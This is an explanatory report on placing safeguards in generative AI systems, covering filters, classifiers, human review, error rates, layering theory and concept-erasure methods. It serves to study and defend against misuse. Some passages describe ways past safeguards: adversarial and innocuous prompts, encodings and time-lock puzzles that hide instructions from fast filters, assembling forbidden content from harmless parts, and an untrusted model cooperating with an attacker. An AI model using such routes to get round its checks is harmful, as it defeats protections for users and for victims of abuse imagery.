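# Where to place content safeguards in a generative AI system: inside the model, on prompts, on outputs, or with human reviewers

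## The four places a safeguard can sit, and how its errors are counted

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a written request, called a prompt. Companies that offer these models forbid some outputs, such as sexual images of children or convincing fake pictures of real people. A company can enforce its policy in four places. It can change the model itself. It can use an input filter to check the prompt before the model generates anything. It can use an output classifier, a separate model that judges content, to check the result before the user sees it. It can also use human review, in which people judge flagged content, suspicious accounts and users' appeals.

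Each safeguard is one layer, and the layers a request passes through in a deployed system make up that system's safeguard stack. Placement matters because each layer works from different information and so makes different mistakes.

### The path of one request

Take a person who uploads a photograph of a colleague to ChatGPT and asks for an edited version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives the route that such a request takes. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards.)

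The first layer acted before the request existed. OpenAI runs classifiers over its training data to keep out explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. A filter at this stage cannot take the prompt or the user into account, so it can remove a kind of picture but cannot stop someone from later putting a harmless kind to harmful use. It is also imprecise. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers an earlier image generator, women appeared disproportionately often in the sexual imagery that the filters removed, which biased the model against depicting women. OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic material. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual content.

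Training turns the data into weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. Further training can teach the model to refuse certain requests.

A language model first checks the request against the policy. If the model refuses, the image generator never runs. If the request passes, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks all text and images before they reach the generator. The stack also checks the upload and the prompt together, since an ordinary photograph and an ordinary-looking instruction can produce a malicious edit when combined.

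An input filter checks the prompt before any picture exists, and the prompt is only a rough guide to what the picture will show. While testing DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that people could get prohibited pictures with harmless words. Some innocent prompts, such as one for a picnic in a park, occasionally produced suggestive images that nobody had asked for. When OpenAI labelled images as safe or unsafe according to their prompts, some of those labelled unsafe turned out to be safe. An input filter will therefore miss some violations and block some permitted images, however accurately it classifies prompts.

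An output classifier checks the finished image. In Images 2.5, the safety reasoning model also does this job and blocks the image if it violates the policy. This can catch violations that come from harmlessly worded prompts or that the generator produces by accident, but the system has to generate the image before blocking it. The image also doesn't contain all the relevant facts, such as whether the colleague agreed to the edit. And because the same model checks both the input and the output, a blind spot in it could let a violation through both checks.

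Some misuse shows up only across many requests. A person might try dozens of variations over several weeks, each of which looks unremarkable alone. To connect them, a company needs to know that they come from the same person. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers who build products on its models to tie every upload to a user and send a stable identifier with each request. For biological risks, OpenAI uses reasoning models and human reviewers to review conversations after the fact, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. Responses can also be milder. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would interrupt attempts to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with a warning, remove the conversation and pause the account for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).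 Account monitoring of this kind limits repeated misuse but does little to prevent the first harmful image.

Human reviewers can weigh context that no classifier receives, such as an account's history or a user's explanation, but they normally see only items that a classifier has flagged or a user has reported. Companies differ in how much they send to people. OpenAI advises developers of riskier products to have people review high-confidence or high-severity flags. According to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026), staff at Runway, which makes generative video tools, review all flagged content by hand, and in 2025 the company sent 516 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that collects them. McDowell gives no count of the flags behind those reports, so the figure doesn't show how often the flags were right.

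### Erasure and refusal training

"Changing the model" can mean either model-internal erasure or refusal training. Model-internal erasure alters the training data or the weights so that the model can no longer produce a kind of content. Researchers call this concept erasure in image and video generators, where it usually means editing a model after training, and unlearning when the target is knowledge in a language model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline but leaves the ability in place.

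The difference between erasure and refusal training matters most when someone tries to get around the safeguard. If erasure has fully worked, a cleverer prompt won't help, because the model can no longer produce the content. After refusal training, the model can still produce it, so the safeguard depends on how reliably the model refuses.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much trained behaviour can do without erasing a model's ability to draw prohibited images. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce such images and ran them in two modes. In instant mode, 685 of the resulting images (22.0%) violated the policy. In thinking mode, where the model reasons and uses tools before it draws, OpenAI ran the prompts repeatedly, and 464 of 6,944 images (6.7%) violated it. Both counts include images that the prompt and image checks would have caught, so those checks don't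 explain the gap. OpenAI attributes the gap to training that turns a bad request into a safe picture, a milder form of refusal. The two modes differ in more than that training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The model still had the ability to draw prohibited images, and did so in about one of every fifteen attempts in thinking mode.

### Hash matching

Perceptual hash matching is a widely used check that involves no judgement about content. It computes a short fingerprint from an image's appearance and compares it with fingerprints of material that people have already identified as illegal. Unlike an ordinary file checksum, the fingerprint still matches after someone resizes or compresses the image. The comparison is a matter of degree. The tool described in *CSAM Detection*, documentation from the moderation software company Hive, returns every match from the index with a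 distance that measures how far the two images differ.

Hash matching recognises only images already on the list, so it misses any picture that no one has yet identified, whether photographed or AI-generated. Companies therefore pair it with classifiers that estimate whether a new image is likely to be abusive. OpenAI does so for uploads, using a library of known material and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit.

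Hash matching therefore suits training data and uploads, and McDowell reports that Runway applies it to both. It is of little use for checking a model's outputs, because almost all of them are new images. It can catch generated images already in circulation when someone uploads them again, and NCMEC also keeps a list of fingerprints for AI-generated abuse material.

### Hosted and open-weight models

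The path above assumes a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can put safeguards between every user and the model. Those safeguards can differ depending on how users reach the model. The people who tested DALL·E 3 for OpenAI used both ChatGPT and the programming interface through which other companies access the model, and the two had partly different safeguards.

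The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Input filters and output classifiers are programs separate from the model, so a person who runs the weights on their own computer can leave them out. The developer receives no requests from that person, so it has no account to monitor or suspend and nothing for human reviewers to check. The only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights, and the person can try to alter the weights too.

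Stating a model's purpose does not restrict how people use it either. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models for classifying content against a written policy, and advised against using them as chatbots. It tested them as chatbots anyway, because people who have the weights can use them that way. A company that publishes its weights is therefore mostly limited to safeguards built into the model itself, and the question becomes how well erasure and refusal training hold up against someone with full access to the model.

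### Counting errors

A layer can err by letting a violating item through or by flagging a permitted one. Four rates describe how often these errors happen, each with its own denominator.

- **Recall** is the share of violating items that a layer catches. The rest is the **miss rate**, so the two sum to one.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of permitted items that a layer wrongly flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really violate the policy.
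- **Base rate** is the share of all traffic that violates the policy.

It is easy to read a false-positive rate of 1% as "1% of flags are wrong". When violations are rare, this is badly off. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 violate the policy, a base rate of 0.1%. Its filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 950 of the 1,000 violating requests and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 permitted requests, which is 9,990. Of 10,940 flags in total, 950 are correct, so precision is about 9%. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

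precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The filter has the same recall and false-positive rate in the laboratory and in service, but its precision depends on the share of requests that violate the policy. If half of them did, as might be the case in a test set, precision would be about 99%. Precision measured on one stream of traffic is therefore a poor guide to precision on another.

If each flag blocks the request, the 9,990 false flags are over-refusals, meaning permitted requests that the system refused. If each flag goes to human reviewers, they spend about nine-tenths of their effort on permitted material. The number of false flags can be very large. Users create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), or about 570 million a day. Checking every image with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag more than 5 million a day.

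Many classifiers give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. A company can shift the balance between the two errors by moving that threshold. The model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns both a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, so a developer can set a different threshold from the built-in one. The table continues the example with invented but plausible rates for two other thresholds.

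| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 10 | 2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 50 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 200 | 44% |

Raising the threshold from low to middle avoids flagging about 1,000 permitted requests for every additional miss, while raising it from middle to high avoids flagging only about 60. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is and what happens when a request is flagged. A low threshold is easier to defend where a flag leads to a second check than where it closes an account.

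Only a better classifier reduces one error without increasing the other. For DALL·E 3's classifier of sexual imagery, OpenAI used tuning and better training data to cut the false-positive rate on one internal benchmark from 22.3% to 10.4%, while recall fell only slightly, from 88.9% to 88.1%. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI estimated the CSAM classifier it released in November 2026 would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. That would make each flag nearly twice as likely to be correct. Among companies that tried the classifier early, reviewers at one confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, while at another a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. These figures look like precision but are hard to compare, because the two companies counted different things as a success and probably had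 different traffic.

Averages also hide differences between groups. OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a report on a single model's performance, for the new classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as showing Black children, against 10% to 16% for the other groups. The researchers praise the disclosure because an organisation needs such figures to decide where to set its threshold and when to bring in human review, and because other makers of these classifiers publish nothing comparable.

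Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which items truly violate the policy. For Images 2.0, OpenAI labelled each picture by the consensus of ten judgements from an automated grader. This is harder on a live service. Reviewers can estimate precision fairly easily by checking the flagged items, but recall is harder to estimate because the misses are among the unflagged ones. In the example above, there are 50 misses among 989,060 unflagged requests, so a reviewer sampling at random would have to read nearly 20,000 to expect to find one.

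### Kinds of evidence

This difficulty is one reason why research on safeguards draws on several kinds of evidence, each good for different questions.

- **Theory** can establish what no filter could achieve, or how much a second layer should add, provided that certain assumptions hold. Whether they hold in a real system is a separate matter.
- **Laboratory tests** use items with known labels, so researchers can measure recall and false-positive rates directly and compare methods on equal terms. They can also test whether layers miss the same items. Their test sets are not real traffic, and their attackers may be less persistent than real ones.
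- **Developers' tests of complete systems** cover the layers as they run together. The developer chooses the prompts and usually does the grading. OpenAI cautions that its own test prompts, which it wrote to provoke violations, don't represent how often such requests occur in use.
- **Platforms' operating records** come from real traffic at full scale. They can show how much a service removes and how often it reverses a decision on appeal, but seldom how much it misses.
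- **Studies of reviewers** measure how accurate people are, how long they take and what the work does to them.
- **Incident reports** prove that a particular failure happened, and sometimes identify the layer responsible. They come without a denominator: nobody knows how many similar attempts the same safeguards stopped.

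## What theory says about filters and about adding layers

A better filter would have caught some of the 50 violating requests that got through in the earlier example. But several groups of theorists have proved that, for some policies, no filter can catch every violation and still let all permitted content through. Ordinary moderation often doesn't meet the assumptions of these proofs, so how much they matter to a company depends on whether its system does.

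### Judging what content does

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) first considers text that describes a computer program. A company might forbid code that behaves as malware. To enforce that rule exactly, a filter would have to determine whether any given program would behave as malware when run. Rice's theorem (1953) rules this out, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

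No filter can always tell whether a program will delete a user's files. A program can be written to carry out any calculation and then delete the files. It deletes them only if the calculation finishes, so a filter that could always predict the deletion could also determine which calculations finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every calculation.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a general condition for a perfect filter to exist. If the model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given text violates it. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on text that would do harm when run as code is not. Any filter that blocks everything an undecidable policy like this forbids must also block infinitely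 many permitted outputs, even if the filter is a language model.

The "infinitely many" in the theorem refers to possible texts, most of which nobody will ever generate, and Amer and colleagues stress that the theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. It also doesn't apply when outputs have a maximum length, because an algorithm could in principle look up each one in a finite list. Images of a fixed size fall under this exception, so undecidability isn't what makes moderating them hard. Nobody could write out the list, because the number of possible colour pictures measuring 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 7.6 million digits. A more basic difficulty is that a word like "suggestive" doesn't settle which pictures belong on it. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies defined by meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated kind of attacker.

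### Disguised content and harmless pieces

Glukhov and colleagues add an argument that allows for the maximum length of real outputs. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule the user specifies, and that the filter has no information about which rules the user can reverse. It also counts a disguised version of forbidden text as forbidden if the recipient can recover the original. For any permitted text A and any forbidden text B, some reversible rule turns B into A. A filter that sees only A can't distinguish an innocent answer from a disguised B, so it must block A to be certain of stopping B. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so the filter must block everything.

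The proof depends on blocking any text that could be a coded message, whereas a moderation service can choose to block only text that is likely to be one. Glukhov and colleagues also accept that the strict result doesn't cover a check that considers the prompt and output together, although undecidability remains a problem there. That is a reason to show an output classifier the prompt as well as the output. The argument probably doesn't cover an image generator that can only draw either, since it can't apply arbitrary rules to a finished picture.

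Their argument about composition doesn't depend on disguising content. A user requests several harmless components in separate conversations and assembles the prohibited thing afterwards. Every output is permitted, so even an accurate filter won't block any of them if it judges outputs one at a time. The user does need to know how the parts fit together, which may be the hard part. For example, a model that prints the alphabet has supplied every letter in a recipe but not how to arrange them. The risk is probably greatest for software, where the parts are useful and can be easy to assemble. A prohibited picture is harder to build from harmless pieces.

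Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat content safeguards as a computer-security problem and use access controls and user monitoring, which can link requests that look harmless individually.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

A company normally wants a filter that costs much less to run than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that this saving can leave a way past the filter. Its main theorem concerns an input filter that runs much faster than the model. The filter's designers can query the model while training the filter but can't inspect the model's weights. The theorem also assumes that innocent prompts are highly varied and that time-lock puzzles exist.

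A time-lock puzzle is a message that is quick to lock but takes others a set amount of computation to open. Opening the standard version requires squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help. If a puzzle takes a minute to open, a filter limited to one second of computation can't read the message, but a model that can run for a minute can.

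A filter could still try to block anything that looks like a locked message, so the proof uses a construction that hides the message in ordinary language. A language model normally uses random numbers to help pick its words. The construction replaces those numbers with the scrambled message, and no fast filter can distinguish the resulting prompts from harmless ones. The target model reverses the process, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction inside.

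This last step limits what the theorem implies for real products. The theorem shows that there is a model no fast input filter can protect, but Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived. An ordinary image generator doesn't unpack its prompts in this way. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts that took more than $60 million. That precedent is a reason for caution, but it gives no estimate of how often a filter will fail. They also prove versions of the theorem that apply to much more powerful filters. In these versions, the model holds a secret key and cooperates with the attacker, so they matter mainly to a company deploying a model it doesn't trust.

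A separate theorem covers output classifiers, and it holds even when the classifier has more computing power than the model. It depends on the assumption that harm is hard to recognise from the output itself. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Graphic imagery is usually much closer to that easy case, but extra computing power can't supply facts missing from the picture, such as whether the subject consented to an edit.

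Ball and colleagues argue from these results that judgement has to happen inside the model. Their theorems establish limits on outside filters but don't show that safeguards inside the model do better. Glukhov and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if a model has any chance of producing a kind of bad output, some prompt can bring it out. This applies to refusal training, which leaves the model able to produce such output. Because neither location offers a guarantee, the usual response is to use several layers.

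### How often two layers miss the same item

Safety engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. For two layers, the joint miss rate measures how often the holes line up.

Suppose the first layer misses a share *p*₁ of violating items and the second a share *p*₂. Score each layer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both layers miss, so the joint miss rate is the average of that product. The covariance of the scores is, by definition, this average minus *p*₁*p*₂. The failure correlation φ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives:

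joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If the misses are unrelated, φ is 0 and the joint miss rate is the product of the layers' individual miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10% then have a joint miss rate of 1%. At φ = 0.5 the rate is 5.5%, and at φ = 1 it is 10%, the same as for one layer. Correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are better. If each layer misses only 1%, a φ of 0.5 makes the joint miss rate about fifty times higher, raising it from 0.01% to about 0.5%.

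Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use the same identity and point out two limits. It applies only when both layers judge the same item, so it can fail when one layer rewrites the prompt before the next sees it. And φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. For example, if two layers miss 10% and 1%, and the weaker one misses everything the stronger one misses, the joint miss rate is 1%. The weaker layer then contributes nothing, yet φ is only about 0.30. It is safer to compare the joint miss rate with the better layer's own miss rate than to rely on φ.

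### Why separately built layers fail together

Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write the same safety-critical program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that independent work doesn't produce independent failures, because some inputs are hard for everyone. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods.

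The argument carries over to safeguards. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a separately built layer misses item *x*. Two such layers both miss that particular item with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all violating items, this comes to:

joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every item is equally hard. Suppose that each layer misses half the items 1% of the time and the other half 19% of the time. Each layer's average miss rate is 10%, so if misses were independent, both layers would miss the same item 1% of the time. They actually do so 1.81% of the time, which is the average of 0.01² and 0.19². A miss by the first layer is evidence that the item is hard, so it raises the chance that the second layer also misses from 10% to 18.1%.

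The joint miss rate rises as difficulty becomes more uneven. If two layers each miss 1% of the easiest nine-tenths of items and 91% of the remaining tenth, each layer's average miss rate is still 10%, but the joint miss rate is about 8.3%. An adaptive attacker who learns which requests are hard to catch and sends only those raises the joint miss rate to 0.91², or about 83%.

Littlewood and Miller's extension gives each method its own difficulty function and replaces the variance with the covariance of the two functions, which can be negative. Suppose one layer misses 1% of the first half of the items and 19% of the second half, while the other layer has the opposite pattern. Each still misses 10% on average, but the joint miss rate is 0.01 × 0.19, or 0.19%, compared with 1% if the layers failed independently. An input filter and an output classifier might come closer to this pattern than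 two input filters would, since a harmlessly worded prompt can produce an obviously prohibited picture. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, judged that nobody could justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They concluded that, in practice, engineers have to measure how often failures coincide.

Their review also covers an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program through a million tests. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single versions. AI models show a similar pattern when they write code. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira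 and colleagues found that combining five models' programs by majority vote gave less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed.

### False positives add up

Most stacks let any layer block a request, so a permitted request gets through only if every layer passes it. With false-positive rates *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ and unrelated errors, the stack wrongly blocks this share of permitted requests:

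1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)(1 − *f*₃)

For rates of 1%, 1% and 2%, the result is 3.95%. In the earlier example of a service with 999,000 permitted requests, that means about 39,500 over-refusals, compared with 9,990 for a single layer at 1%.

The layers wrongly flag fewer requests in total when their errors overlap. The total would be 2%, the rate of the worst layer, if the three layers' errors overlapped as much as their rates allow, and 4% if they never overlapped. Two similar layers therefore tend to add less protection than two different ones, but also fewer over-refusals.

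A company can instead block content only when both of two layers flag it. If the layers err independently, and each has a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-positive rate, this cuts the combined false-positive rate from about 2% to 0.01%. It also raises the combined miss rate from 1% to 19%, because either layer can now let a violation through.

### When a correlated layer is still worth adding

A second layer reduces misses if it catches anything the first lets through. The gain is smaller when the two layers tend to miss the same violations, and it disappears only when the second misses everything the first does. A layer that can't see the violation also adds very little, however accurate it is in general. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with invented rates for attacks that hide malicious instructions in a retrieved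 document. In their example, 80% of these attacks succeed when the model's own training is the only safeguard. Adding an input filter that doesn't read retrieved documents lowers this only to 76%, and then adding an output filter lowers it to 42%.

The table below uses the earlier example of a service with 1,000 violating requests in a million. Each of two layers misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted requests, and their false positives are independent. The first layer alone misses 100 violations. The second layer adds about 9,890 false flags in every row.

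| φ for misses | Violations both layers miss | Extra violations caught by the second layer | New false flags per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63 | 157 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 220 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 | 549 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | no extra catches |

At φ = 0.5, the second layer catches half as many of the remaining misses as it would if the layers' errors were independent, but that is still 45 out of 100. The last column is pessimistic if the layers also share false positives. If φ is the same for both kinds of error, new false flags fall in proportion to extra catches, so the ratio between them stays at about 110 for any φ below 1. The second layer costs the same to run whatever the correlation, so a highly correlated layer can still be poor value.

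The company could also try to catch more violations by lowering the first layer's threshold. In the earlier threshold table, moving from the middle setting to the low one added about 1,000 false flags for each extra violation caught. Even a second layer with φ = 0.8 would block fewer permitted requests than that for each violation it stopped.

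## Laboratory tests of removing content from the model

The calculations above start from known miss rates. To estimate the miss rate after erasing content from a model, researchers request that content and count the outputs that still contain it. An erased model doesn't flag anything, so it has no false-positive rate in the ordinary sense. Its errors on permitted requests are pictures that look worse or don't match the prompt, or wrong answers to harmless questions. A low miss rate therefore means little without a measure of how well the model still handles permitted requests.

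### Filtering the training data

A developer can run a classifier over the training data, delete what it flags and train the model on the rest. Applying a new rule this way means retraining the model. In *ActErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call this expensive and add that prompts that seem safe may still produce the unwanted content. An early version of DALL·E 3 could produce sexual content despite OpenAI's data filters, which suggests that they are right about this. Most research on image models therefore focuses on editing finished models.

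### Fine-tuning a diffusion model away from a concept

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At step *t*, the network takes the half-finished picture *x* and the prompt *c* and predicts the noise still in the picture, written ε(*x*, *c*, *t*). It can also predict the noise with an empty prompt, ∅. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's contribution.

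Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, applies this difference in reverse. It keeps a frozen copy of the original network, with predictions ε₀, and trains a second copy so that its prediction for the unwanted concept *c* matches this target:

target = ε₀(*x*, ∅, *t*) − η[ε₀(*x*, *c*, *t*) − ε₀(*x*, ∅, *t*)]

The first term is the original model's prediction with no prompt. If the target were this term alone, the edited model would learn to ignore the concept's name. The bracketed term is the concept's contribution, and subtracting it pushes the picture away from the concept, with a strength set by the positive number η. Training reduces the squared difference between the edited model's prediction and the target over many half-finished pictures.

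Later methods change what the model trains on or which part of it is edited. In *OPSD-Erase*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier edits are incomplete because they train on half-finished pictures unlike those the edited model produces in use. Their method starts the edited model from pure noise and trains it, at each step, to change the picture for a forbidden prompt as the original model would for a safe replacement, such as a dog in place of a cat. It also trains the edited model to match the original on unrelated prompts, to preserve the rest of its behaviour.

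*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) edits the text encoder, which turns a prompt into the numbers that guide the image generator, and leaves the generator unchanged. A small second network learns to distinguish encoded forbidden prompts from encoded harmless ones, and the encoder is trained so that this network can't tell them apart. The edit takes about five seconds with 250 pairs of prompts, compared with 0.7 hours for ESD.

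### Closed-form editing of attention weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from 2024, needs no training at all. In Stable Diffusion, words influence the picture through attention layers, which multiply each word's embedding *c* (a list of numbers that represents it) by matrices of weights. For each such matrix, UCE replaces the original *W*₀ with the *W* that minimises:

Σ*ᵢ* ‖*Wcᵢ* − *vᵢ*‖² + Σ*ⱼ* ‖*Wcⱼ* − *W*₀*cⱼ*‖²

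The first sum runs over the concepts to erase. Each *vᵢ* is the output that the original matrix gives for a replacement, for example "art" in place of "Van Gogh", so this sum is small when the forbidden word acts like its replacement. The second sum runs over concepts to preserve, and it is small when their outputs stay as they were. Because the objective is ordinary least squares, setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

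*W* = (Σ*ᵢ* *vᵢcᵢ*ᵀ + Σ*ⱼ* *W*₀*cⱼcⱼ*ᵀ)(Σ*ᵢ* *cᵢcᵢ*ᵀ + Σ*ⱼ* *cⱼcⱼ*ᵀ)⁻¹

The edit takes about two seconds, but its formula controls the output only for embeddings on the two lists, so a wording on neither list may still lead to the forbidden picture. The model uses the same matrix for every word, so changing the output for one embedding also changes it for similar embeddings, unless they are on the list to preserve.

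### Unlearning in language models

Unlearning has to suppress knowledge that a language model can express in countless ways, so many methods act on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Circuit breaking, a leading example, trains small additions to the weights at several layers, using one set of texts to forget and another to retain. If *h*₀ and *h* are the activations before and after the edit, the training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

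*a* · max(0, cos(*h*₀(forget), *h*(forget))) + *b* · ‖*h*₀(retain) − *h*(retain)‖

The first term reaches zero once the new activations for forbidden text point in a direction unrelated to the old ones, which scrambles the information that later layers need. The second term keeps activations for ordinary text unchanged. A variant adds latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the activations to trigger the unwanted behaviour and then train the model against it.

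### How much content the edits leave

The results from 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. In *CGCE*, Nguyen and Patel (2025) retested the erasure methods ESD and UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model from 2022. They used I2P, a standard collection of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The unedited model produced nudity for 36.4% of the prompts, ESD for 8.6% and UCE for 6.2%. On prompts optimised to get past erasure, both edited models produced nudity more than 70% of the time.

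Even the figures for ordinary prompts are unreliable. Zheng and colleagues list ESD at 31.2% for the same model and prompt collection, only slightly below the unedited model's 34.7%. Different detector thresholds and variants of ESD could explain some of the discrepancy between papers. That discrepancy is much larger than the usual improvement of a new method over an old one, so rankings are mainly useful within a single paper.

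The table gives results from two 2026 papers. A CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the requested objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions. Higher scores are better on both, and both use prompts that don't request the erased content.

| Test | Model | Content erased | Test prompts | Images still violating | Score on permitted prompts |
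|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farashah and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity | Three adversarial sets, averaged | 92.6% → 1.1% | CLIP 31.45 → 30.72 |
| Farashah and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Nudity | Three adversarial sets, averaged | 42.8% → 7.5% | CLIP 32.25 → 31.13 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Sexual content | Users' prompts | 34.7% → 0.5% | CLIP 30.97 → 30.79 |
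| Zheng and colleagues | Z-Image | Sexual content | Users' prompts | 10.6% → 1.1% | GenEval 61.2 → 59.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Z-Image | Seven kinds of unsafe content | Users' prompts | 12.2% → 4.1% | GenEval 61.2 → 55.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues, ESD-style edit | Z-Image | Seven kinds of unsafe content | Users' prompts | 12.2% → 1.3% | GenEval 61.2 → 14.5 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the new methods come close to complete removal, at least for text prompts. Removing content from newer models is harder. Farashah and colleagues took the encoders they had edited for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and moved them into FLUX.1-dev, another recent model that uses encoders of the same design. Without any training on FLUX itself, this reduced the average violation rate from 66.2% to 24.5%. Methods that edit FLUX's weights also leave much of the content in place. In Nguyen and Patel's tests, the better of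 two such methods, EraseFlow, reduced nudity on users' prompts from 38.6% to 10.5%, but 41.8% of prompts in the hardest adversarial set still succeeded.

Video results look similar. A fine-tuning method for video models reduced the share of frames showing nudity from 59.9% to 9.2% in HunyuanVideo, and from 36.4% to 10.6% in the larger CogVideoX model. Nguyen and Patel's method did better than these edits on both FLUX and video. But it detects and alters encoded prompts while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone running an open-weight model can omit it, as they can any other filter.

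All of these percentages depend on an automated detector. Farashah and colleagues checked FLUX images that NudeNet, the usual detector, had counted as failures and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. They rescored the same images with LlavaGuard, a model that assesses the whole picture against a safety policy. For one prompt set, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the unedited model's images and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. After erasure, the figures fell to 12.2% and 0.3%. On the hardest set, they were 48.1% and 16.5% after erasure, so detector error doesn't account for every failure. Both detectors flagged fewer images after the edit, but they gave very different estimates of how much nudity there was to begin with.

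### Damage to permitted images

The ESD-style edit in the table's last row left less unsafe content than the method in the row above, but only because the model stopped drawing most of what people requested. The model's GenEval score fell by about three-quarters. A detector can't find violence in images that show nothing recognizable. Zheng and colleagues don't count this as successful erasure.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a similar case on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One method, SAeUron, reached an average erasure rate of 100%, but the average CLIP score for ordinary pictures, which measures how well they match their prompts, fell from 25.75 to 14.07. The paper's own method, CeFlune, erased slightly less, at 96.8%, but had a CLIP score of 24.57.

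Averages over ordinary prompts can also miss problems close to the erased concept. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing "car" left "red car" available, while erasing "red car" affected pictures of a red bus. Standard tests detect neither the incomplete removal nor the damage to related content, which is a kind of over-refusal. In *GrOCE*, Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) attribute such effects to overlap inside the model. Van Gogh's style shares weights with impressionism and visible brushstrokes, so they think perfectly clean removal is infeasible.

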